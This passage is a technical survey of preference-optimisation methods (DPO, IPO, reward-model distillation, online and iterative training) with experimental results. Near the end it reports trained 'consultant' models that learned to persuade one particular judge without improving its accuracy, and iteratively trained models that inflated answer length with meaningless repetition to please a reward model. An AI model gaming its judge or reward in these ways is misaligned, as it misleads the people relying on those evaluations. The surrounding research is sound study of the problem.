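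For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. Runs that allowed a large divergence peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. The 1B model had the lowest win rates, moved much further from the reference model and began to deteriorate almost immediately.

DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model at the same β and deteriorated less, and at 6.9B it showed little or no over-optimisation. But the same β does not restrain the model equally under each loss. The IPO loss in this experiment was (βh − 1)², which sets a target of 1/β for the margin h, while DPO has no target. Some of IPO's advantage may come from its runs moving less far from the reference model.

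The researchers also fitted a formula that earlier work had used for RLHF. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and a and b as fitted constants,

win rate ≈ d · ( a − b log d )

This curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The good fit therefore shows a similar rise and fall in RLHF and DPO, but it is little evidence of whether the causes are the same.

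A length penalty did not stop a 2.8B model from over-optimising, and it may have made the problem worse. After a correction for length, the penalised model had higher win rates than the standard one, but it did worse at small divergences.

The usual training measurements were poor predictors of win rate. Under DPO and SLiC, the accuracy with which the implicit reward ranked response pairs had almost no relation to win rate. Under IPO there was a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss was no better a predictor.

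In these runs, the win rate first improved and then declined as the implicit reward of held-out chosen summaries fell. This happened under all three losses, including IPO, so moderate displacement accompanied better summaries.

A finite target did not prevent displacement in a smaller test either. Rafailov and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a tree with three options at each step. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths absent from the training data, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated runs gave noisy results, as expected when many policies fit the data equally well. Razin and colleagues also found displacement under IPO, in language models with one-word answers.

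A further test with Gemma 2 2B on the HH dialogue dataset showed the same rise and fall under DPO and SLiC but did not include IPO, so this work's evidence that IPO over-optimises less comes from one model family and one summarisation dataset.

### Later comparisons with DPO

In the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, IPO and DPO performed about equally well.

| Model and test | DPO | IPO |
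|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ArenaHard | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six maths benchmarks | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, six maths benchmarks | 32.8% | 32.3% |

The largest difference, on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B, shrinks slightly if one averages each method's three best settings instead of taking the single best. The averages are 26.2% for DPO and 27.1% for IPO, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0 points.

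The best settings may explain why the two methods performed so similarly. The best β for IPO on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001, which sets a target of 500 nats. If both responses had 182 tokens, the average that *ECHO* reports for its UltraFeedback pairs, reaching the target would take an average change of about 1.4 nats per token. One pass through the data probably never got that far. While the margin is far below the target, the IPO loss pushes every pair apart with nearly constant force and never reverses, so this comparison gives little evidence of whether a finite target helps. On maths with Qwen2.5-7B, the best β was 0.05, which sets a much closer target of 10 nats, but IPO still did no better than DPO.

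Huang and colleagues included IPO in their experiments with models that describe images. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose at first, then dropped noticeably after about 1,000 steps. Under IPO it barely changed, which the researchers attribute to IPO's conservative regularisation. The size of IPO's target may be enough to explain the flat curve. DPO reached a margin of about 27, which is a log-ratio gap of 270 nats at their β of 0.1. If IPO used the same β, its target was a gap of 5 nats, or a margin of only 0.5, so its reward curves would look flat on a scale suited to DPO even if it met the target exactly.

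Keeping the chosen reward steady did not reliably reduce hallucination. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, the 14B model's score fell from 88.5 to 86.9 with DPO but rose slightly to 88.7 with IPO. The 8B model's score fell from 88.8 to 86.9 with DPO and to 85.6 with IPO.

### Rejected responses at zero probability

The unbounded margin also explains why DPO's optimum can give chosen responses almost no probability, as Fisch and colleagues proved. Once a rejected response has zero probability, the margin is infinite even if the chosen response has a probability of one in a billion.

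They also show how training can approach such a solution, using a model that picks each word independently of the others. Suppose its vocabulary is "good", "bad", "clear" and "answer", all equally likely at first. The chosen response is "good clear answer" and the rejected one is "bad clear answer". Each update raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. These are the resulting probabilities:

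| Log-ratio gap (nats) | "good clear answer" (chosen) | "good good good" (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 96% |

The chosen response gains a little probability, then loses nearly all of it to a response that repeats the word that distinguished it. Fisch and colleagues prove that DPO favours such repetitions in models of this kind when both responses have the same length. In real language models, a word's probability depends on its context, so the example only illustrates the danger.

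DPO would keep moving down this table, whereas IPO would stop at a gap of 2 nats at τ = 0.25, or 5 nats at τ = 0.1. A finite target prevents the worst outcome here, but only a fairly small target keeps the chosen response above its starting probability.

### Taking the target from a reward model

IPO gives every pair the same target margin. Fisch and colleagues point out that, as a result, more evidence that one response is better than another can bring their scores closer together. Suppose X is preferred to Y, and Y to Z. IPO can fit both labels exactly, which puts X ahead of Z by twice the target margin. If a judge also prefers X to Z directly, that pair gets the same target as the others, and the best fit to all three labels reduces X's lead over Z to four thirds of the target.

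Their remedy is *reward-model distillation*, which gives each pair its own target. A developer first trains an explicit reward model r on the preference data, then trains the policy with the loss

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βh )²

where h is now the log-ratio gap between y₁ and y₂. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.2 gives a target of 2 nats, and a difference of 3 gives 30. The rewards are finite, so the targets are too. Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as the special case in which every chosen response has a reward of 1 and every rejected one a reward of 0. Distillation can also use pairs that nobody has labelled, because the reward model supplies the target.

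Those extra pairs are what could distinguish learning from inflation. If the only pair is A and B, and the reward model puts A ahead by ln 4, the intended, inflated and displaced policies all have zero loss again. A second pair, A and C, separates them. With β at 1, its loss for each policy depends on how the reward model rates C:

| Reward model's rating of C | Intended | Inflated | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
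| ln 4 above A | 4.60 | 18.85 | 0.18 |
| ln 4 below A | 0.40 | 2.46 | 10.20 |

The inflated policy never has the lowest loss. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible response, the policy with the lowest loss is the one RLHF would find with the same reward model. The quality of that policy depends on how well the reward model rates responses like C. In their experiments, they distilled on the preference pairs themselves, which constrains the probability of unseen responses no more than IPO does.

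To allow for errors in the reward model, they also propose a pessimistic version that seeks the best worst-case result over a set of plausible reward models. In practice, it adds a penalty proportional to KL( π_ref ‖ π ), which measures how much probability the policy has taken from responses the reference model would write. The inflated policy has the largest such divergence of the three examples, so this penalty does discourage inflation.

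The penalty's effect depends on which responses are used to estimate it. Part of their theoretical analysis uses only the chosen and rejected responses, estimating the penalty as −log π(y_c) − log π(y_r). This gives 4.6 for the intended policy, 9.2 for the displaced one and 2.4 for the inflated one. Estimated this way, the penalty encourages inflation, as an NLL term does.

### Testing distillation on biased preferences

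Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on Reddit summaries, with preferences that depended misleadingly on length. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human judgments and used it to relabel all the preference pairs. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, and scored the trained policies with the oracle. All the policies and reward models started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model.

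When the longer summary won at most half the time, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO. This was the harder setting because the oracle tends to favour longer summaries. The best results generally came from an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. Adding the pessimistic penalty to DPO without distillation gave no advantage over the distillation methods, so most of the benefit seems to come from the reward model's targets.

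The ensemble worked partly because the researchers knew what the bias was. They built the five subsets around length, and when the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched a reward model with the opposite bias. An ensemble of different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain.

Without a deliberate bias, the ensemble method's improvement over DPO was small. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, the ensemble method beat the fine-tuned starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 64.2%. In direct comparisons between the two methods, the ensemble method won 49.7% and DPO won 46.9%, with the rest tied.

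## Collecting new preferences from the current model

In iterative preference collection, the current policy generates new responses, a labeller compares them, DPO trains the policy on the new pairs, and the cycle repeats. This supplies comparisons that the original dataset lacks. For example, a dataset that compares only responses A and B cannot show whether response C is better than either.

### The loop and its settings

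*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes schedules by the number of training steps between updates of the model that writes the responses. Offline DPO never updates that model, online DPO updates it at every step, and semi-online DPO updates it every five, ten or a hundred steps. Older iterative recipes use a few large rounds, each with its own dataset.

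The policy usually generates several responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so the scores typically come from a reward model trained on earlier comparisons. For maths problems, a program can check the final answer instead.

Developers must also decide whether to keep training on old preference pairs. In the larger of the two experiments in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained each round on all the data collected so far. Old pairs help the model remember what it learned from them, but they also keep widening the likelihood gap between the preferred and rejected responses without adding any evidence about responses outside the pair.

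The choice of reference model can change which response the policy favours. Xiong and colleagues keep the original model as the reference throughout, whereas Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, replace it with the latest policy in every round. Suppose the first round produced the inflated policy, and C is worth 2 points, A 1 point, and B and D nothing. If the second round finds the best policy for its objective, using the original model as the reference gives C a probability of 0.88 and A 0.05. Using the inflated policy as the reference gives C 0.43 and A 0.51, because the KL penalty now penalises moving away from the inflated probabilities.

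One more such round would raise C to 0.76. But each reset also weakens the constraint on the policy. Each perfect round applies the factor exp(r/β) again, so three such rounds with β at 0.1 produce the same policy as one with β at about 0.033.

### What a fresh pair tests

The table shows what happens when each of the three example policies writes two responses independently.

| Two fresh responses | Intended | Inflated | Displaced |
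|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is C or D | 94% | 44% | over 99% |
| A against B | 2% | 18% | 0.02% |
| A or B against C or D | 37.5% | 37.5% | 4.9% |
| C against D | 28% | 3% | 48% |
| The same response twice | 32% | 41% | 48% |

Only comparisons of A or B with C or D can show whether A and B have too much probability or too little. These comparisons are as common under the inflated policy as under the intended one, but they are rare under the displaced policy. Sampling from the displaced policy would soon show whether C is better than D, but could take a long time to show that A is better than both. Sampling corrects inflation most slowly if the measure is how often C and D are tested, because the inflated policy tests them least often and produces the most comparisons between A and B, which a judge has already compared.

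When an informative comparison does occur, it has a strong effect. The inflated policy gives A a 95% chance of beating C, so if the judge prefers C, the pair's weight in the update is 0.95, compared with 0.2 for the original pair.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* gives a more general rule. For a small step, and ignoring the effect of updates for other responses, a response's implicit reward changes in proportion to its frequency in the pairs multiplied by an error, which is its true win probability minus the one the policy implies. A response that never appears in the pairs therefore gets no correction, and one that the policy rarely writes gets little.

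The same rule makes a common phrase hard to remove. If half of a model's answers open with "Certainly", then half of all fresh pairs compare an answer that opens this way with one that does not. When 90% of answers open this way, only 18% of pairs offer that comparison, and at 99% only 2% do. A labeller who dislikes the phrase therefore has fewer chances to reject it as it spreads.

### Averaging the loss over current responses

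Cho argues that the loss itself should be an average over responses from the current policy, because those are the responses users will see. Let L be the DPO loss for a pair. The proposed objective is

J = E[ L ], with y and y′ both drawn from π

Changing the policy now changes J in two ways, through the loss on each pair and through how often the policy produces that pair. The product rule, together with the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, gives

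∇J = E[ L · ( ∇log π(y|x) + ∇log π(y′|x) ) + ∇L ]

The last term is the ordinary DPO gradient. The rest involves the likelihoods of both responses, the chosen and the rejected.

Training moves against the gradient, so with the usual positive loss the added term lowers both likelihoods in proportion to L. (The term appears in the post with the opposite sign.) The average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero, so subtracting the average loss from L doesn't change the expected gradient. The term therefore makes pairs with an above-average loss less probable and those with a below-average loss more probable, which agrees with Cho's explanation that it makes the model more likely to write responses on which the DPO loss is already low.

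However, a policy can have a low loss on a pair by ranking its responses correctly, even if both are bad. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a good one with a reference probability of 0.1 and a bad one with 0.9, and the judge always prefers the good one. With β at 1, a policy that always gives the good answer has a loss of 0.69, because every fresh pair contains the same answer twice. A policy that gives each answer half the time has an average loss of 0.40, so minimising the full objective would keep the bad answer in use. Most online methods avoid this by treating fresh responses as ordinary data and leaving out the added term.

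Cho also considers reusing old pairs, weighting each by the product of its two responses' ratios π/π_ref, which measure how much more probable the responses have become. For the pair A and B, the weight is 1 under the intended policy, 9 under the inflated one and 0.01 under the displaced one. Inflation would make the old pair count for more, and no weight can add a comparison with C. The ratios are far more extreme for real responses. If both responses gain 10 nats of log-probability, the weight is nearly 500 million. Cho expects the variance of such estimates to grow quickly as the policy changes.

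### IPO with fresh responses

The original IPO compares the policy with whatever model generated the dataset. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, compare it with itself. Both responses come from the current policy, and a trained preference model estimates the probability p that the first is better. The loss is

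p · ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + (1 − p) · ( h + 1/(2τ) )²

where h is again the gap between the two log-ratios. For a single pair, the minimum lies at h = (2p − 1)/(2τ). With τ at 0.1, the target is 3 nats when p is 0.8 and zero when p is 0.5, so a doubtful preference no longer gets the same target as a clear one.

Training stops changing the policy, on average, when

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( P(y beats a response from π) / τ )

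The policy appears on both sides of this condition. A policy that satisfies it is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two copies of the model, so neither copy could do better by changing its policy alone. The objective of each is to produce the preferred response while staying close to the reference model. Calandriello and colleagues also show that, if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO.

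The experiments used a 770-million-parameter model that summarised news articles, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons with online DPO and 79.1% with reinforcement learning. IPO worked best with τ set to 1, which limits the target gap to half a nat over a whole summary. The model could almost certainly reach that target, unlike the 500-nat target given by IPO's best setting in the tuned offline comparison. The result is therefore better evidence for a finite target than the offline comparison, though it comes from one small model and one task.

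A variant that draws responses from a mixture of the current and reference models did about as well as online IPO. It worked best with a weight of 0.125 on the reference model. For the inflated policy in the four-response example, that mixture would raise the share of pairs containing C or D from 44% to 53%.

The online versions of both DPO and IPO clearly beat the offline versions. Calandriello and colleagues say the setting strongly favoured online methods, because the starting model could already write good summaries. The online runs also used prompts from the news dataset used for testing, whereas the human preference data came from Reddit posts.

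### Offline and online training compared

Xiong and colleagues compared offline and iterative DPO using the same number of labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on dialogue, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Offline DPO used 77,000 pairs from the starting model. Iterative DPO began with 25,000 of those pairs and added 52,000 labels for newer responses. The average reward was 0.27 before preference training, 2.15 after offline DPO and 2.67 after iterative DPO. On prompts from a different dataset, offline DPO scored 1.71 and iterative DPO 2.46. The researchers used the same reward model to pick the best offline checkpoint, which makes the offline baseline stronger than usual.

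Xu and colleagues likewise found that DPO performs worse when the policy's own responses differ from those in the dataset. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, reducing this mismatch improved the results. PPO, which samples from the current policy throughout training, beat DPO in all their tests. They compare their best-known figure, a 22.4% success rate on programming-contest problems, with the 16.4% of an earlier system, AlphaCode, not with offline DPO.

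In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy and lowering the likelihood of some responses both generally improve preference training. DPO does the latter even on a fixed dataset.

Lanchantin and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of the schedules, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one set of models on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, and another on user requests, where a reward model labelled the responses. GRPO in the table is a reinforcement learning method.

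| Training | Steps between updates of the sampling model | Maths (Math500) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so the online and semi-online DPO results are hard to tell apart, while offline DPO is clearly behind. The gap is largest for chat, but that comparison was uneven. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes. Offline training would reuse the same pairs on every pass, while online training uses new responses and labels each time.

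Sampling also seems to have prevented displacement on the maths problems. The log-probabilities of the chosen solutions did not fall substantially, and adding an NLL term did not help, whereas it had a large effect in Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization. However, the entropy of the next-token distribution dropped sharply under every schedule except offline DPO, where it was measured on the old model's responses, so a drop could not have been detected. Accuracy also rose, so the drop in entropy was not simply a sign of inflation, but a model whose responses vary little produces fewer distinct responses to compare in later rounds. Rewarding entropy did not reliably keep it stable.

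Other comparisons suggest that sampling new responses helps only when there are enough labels. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applied DPO to a model of protein structure and, for one protein, measured similarity to a target structure on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 labels, online and offline training did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every number of labels tested.

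Even careful comparisons of online and offline DPO are rarely exact. *Humanline* (2025) used the same reward model for both but discarded online pairs with too small a difference in reward, about 18% of the total, and added 22% more prompts to compensate. Both methods then trained on about the same amount of data, but the online data had more varied prompts, which may have given online DPO an advantage.

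Semi-online training takes less engineering work than online training. *CoRe* (2026), a system that rewrites queries for video search, collects each set of preferences once and trains on it for a full pass. It copies new parameters to the sampling servers once per phase, whereas online training would have to do so at every one of tens of thousands of weekly steps. Each label can add a separate expense. In Cho's example of a model that proposes molecules, comparing two of them could mean synthesising and testing both. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defends continued work on offline methods because they are simpler and may come with convergence guarantees, and suggests that an offline loss without DPO's flaws might narrow the gap with online methods.

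### How much of the gain comes from the labeller

Iterative training often both replaces old responses with new ones and brings in a separate reward or preference model to label them. Xiong and colleagues tested a version that collected no further labels from the 13-billion-parameter model. Instead, a smaller reward model, trained only on the original pairs, labelled the new responses. This version reached a reward of 2.59, which is more than four fifths of the gain from 2.15 to 2.67, without any new outside judgment. The difference was larger when GPT-4 judged responses to 100 dialogue prompts, a small sample. With ties counted as half a win, the version labelled by the 13-billion-parameter model scored 65% against offline DPO, and the version labelled by the smaller model scored 57%.

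That version also shows why several small rounds can work better than one large one. It uses rejection sampling, which draws responses from the current model and keeps each with a probability that depends on its reward, so the kept responses resemble the output of a better policy. If the best response has a reward 1 higher than a typical one and β is 0.1, moving to the final policy in one step means accepting only about one response in 22,000. Splitting the move into 11 steps raises the acceptance rate to about 40% at each step.

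Zhang and colleagues examined the labeller more directly. They trained two sizes of Pythia on the same initial preference data, either offline or in three iterations. The iterative models won more often against the starting model, even though the preference model that labelled their new responses had learned from the same data and so could not add information about what people prefer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a separate preference model extracts more from the original pairs than DPO's implicit reward does. The preference model rated newly generated responses more accurately, and its resistance to random labels also fits this explanation. They also attribute part of the gain to fresh sampling.

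Their alternative, DP3O, keeps the original pairs but replaces each all-or-nothing label with a blend of that label and the preference model's estimated probability. It performed about as well as iterative DPO and reduced training time by about 42%. Like reward-model distillation, the blended label gives each pair a finite target margin. DP3O benefits from a better labeller, but it adds no comparisons with C and D, so its targets still cannot distinguish the three example policies.

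### Two rounds of debate training

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, applied several of these remedies together. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model argued for different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The researchers tested whether training models to win would also help the judge find the right answer.

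Each debate had two turns. The model in training wrote two alternative speeches for the first turn, then two alternative second speeches to follow each of them, which produced three pairs per debate. With 1,252 questions and one debate for each side, a round of training added 7,512 pairs. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in the model's answer at the end of the debates that followed from that speech.

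The loss used these rewards as soft labels. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two speeches, the target probability that the first is better is σ( 7 · (r₁ − r₂) ). Rewards of 0.7 and 0.5 give a target of 80%. With β at 0.5, the DPO part of the loss is lowest for this pair at a log-ratio gap of 2.8 nats, and the optimal gap for any pair is at most 14 nats. Arnesen and colleagues also added a supervised term, with a weight of 0.005, to raise the probability of the better speech. If this term acts on the total log-likelihood, its initial gradient on that speech's log-likelihood is about 3% of DPO's in this example.

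After the first round, the trained model generated another 7,512 pairs. The researchers added these to the original pairs and trained again, starting from the supervised fine-tuned model rather than the first-round model. Any inflation or displacement in the first-round model's weights therefore could not carry over directly, although it could still affect the speeches that model wrote for the second dataset.

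The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against the other checkpoints, compared with 31% for the fine-tuned model. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and the speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words as before.

Yet in the sample transcript, one speech by the fully trained model repeats the fragment "It's not big, but" dozens of times. Arnesen and colleagues do not attribute this to the loss. A shift in likelihood could cause such a loop, but so could a judge that rewards quotation or the tendency of small models to repeat themselves. One transcript does not show how common the problem was. The researchers also did not report the likelihood of the chosen speeches, and they did not test the supervised term and the restart separately, so the effect of each is unknown.

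### When the labeller has a weakness

The same researchers trained a "consultant", a model that argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Training raised the rate at which it convinced the judge from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no better at finding the right answer. The consultant used 70% fewer quotations, though this figure varied widely, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. The debaters' win rates under the trained judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o. For the consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what persuaded one particular judge.

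Fresh samples give a policy more opportunities to find such weaknesses. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, using a reward model to label preferences. Without a length penalty, its answers became nearly three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. They report a final length-corrected win rate of 12% on AlpacaEval 2.0, though one of their tables lists 45.5% for the same method, perhaps from an earlier round. When they applied a length penalty from the second round on, the final model reached 50.5%, and answers did not get significantly longer between rounds.

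Extra passes over the first round's pairs brought no significant gain, so the new data seems to have helped on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, however, a single round of DPO won 22.1% of comparisons, more than three rounds with the length penalty (20.7%) or without it (18.1%). With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K also fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third.

Lanchantin and colleagues saw a larger loss of this kind when online DPO on user requests lowered their model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both requests and maths problems instead raised the score to 57.3% and gave a slightly better chat score than training on requests alone. Sampling from the current policy widens the range of responses that training covers, but only for the prompts in the dataset.

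### Labelling with the model's own implicit reward

A DPO policy already assigns a reward to every response, so it can label its own output with almost no extra work. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tried this with two models already trained with one round of DPO. They had each model generate several responses to a prompt and scored each response by how much more probable it was under the latest policy than under the previous one. They then used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a new preference pair, and the latest policy as the reference model for the next round.

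In the four-response example, labelling new pairs by the policy's own implicit reward would make both kinds of error worse. Under the inflated policy, B has an implicit reward of 0.41 and C has −1.16, so a new pair of B and C would get the label "B is better", although a judge has already rejected B and no one has judged C. Training on that label would take still more probability from C. The displaced policy would label C better than A, whatever the quality of C.

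The labels in the experiment did show one such error, a bias towards longer responses. The responses with the highest implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those with the lowest, whereas the original preference data had almost no length bias. A small rise in likelihood on every token would have this effect. Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each character from the reward and adjusted the penalty until the average difference in length was close to zero.

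They also mixed original preference pairs into every round, because the implicit reward is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. With both corrections, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 8.02 points for a model based on Zephyr and by 9.35 for one based on Llama 3. This shows that implicit rewards can contain useful information about new responses. However, the original pairs can correct only mistakes about the responses they compare, and the new responses are judged only by the model itself.
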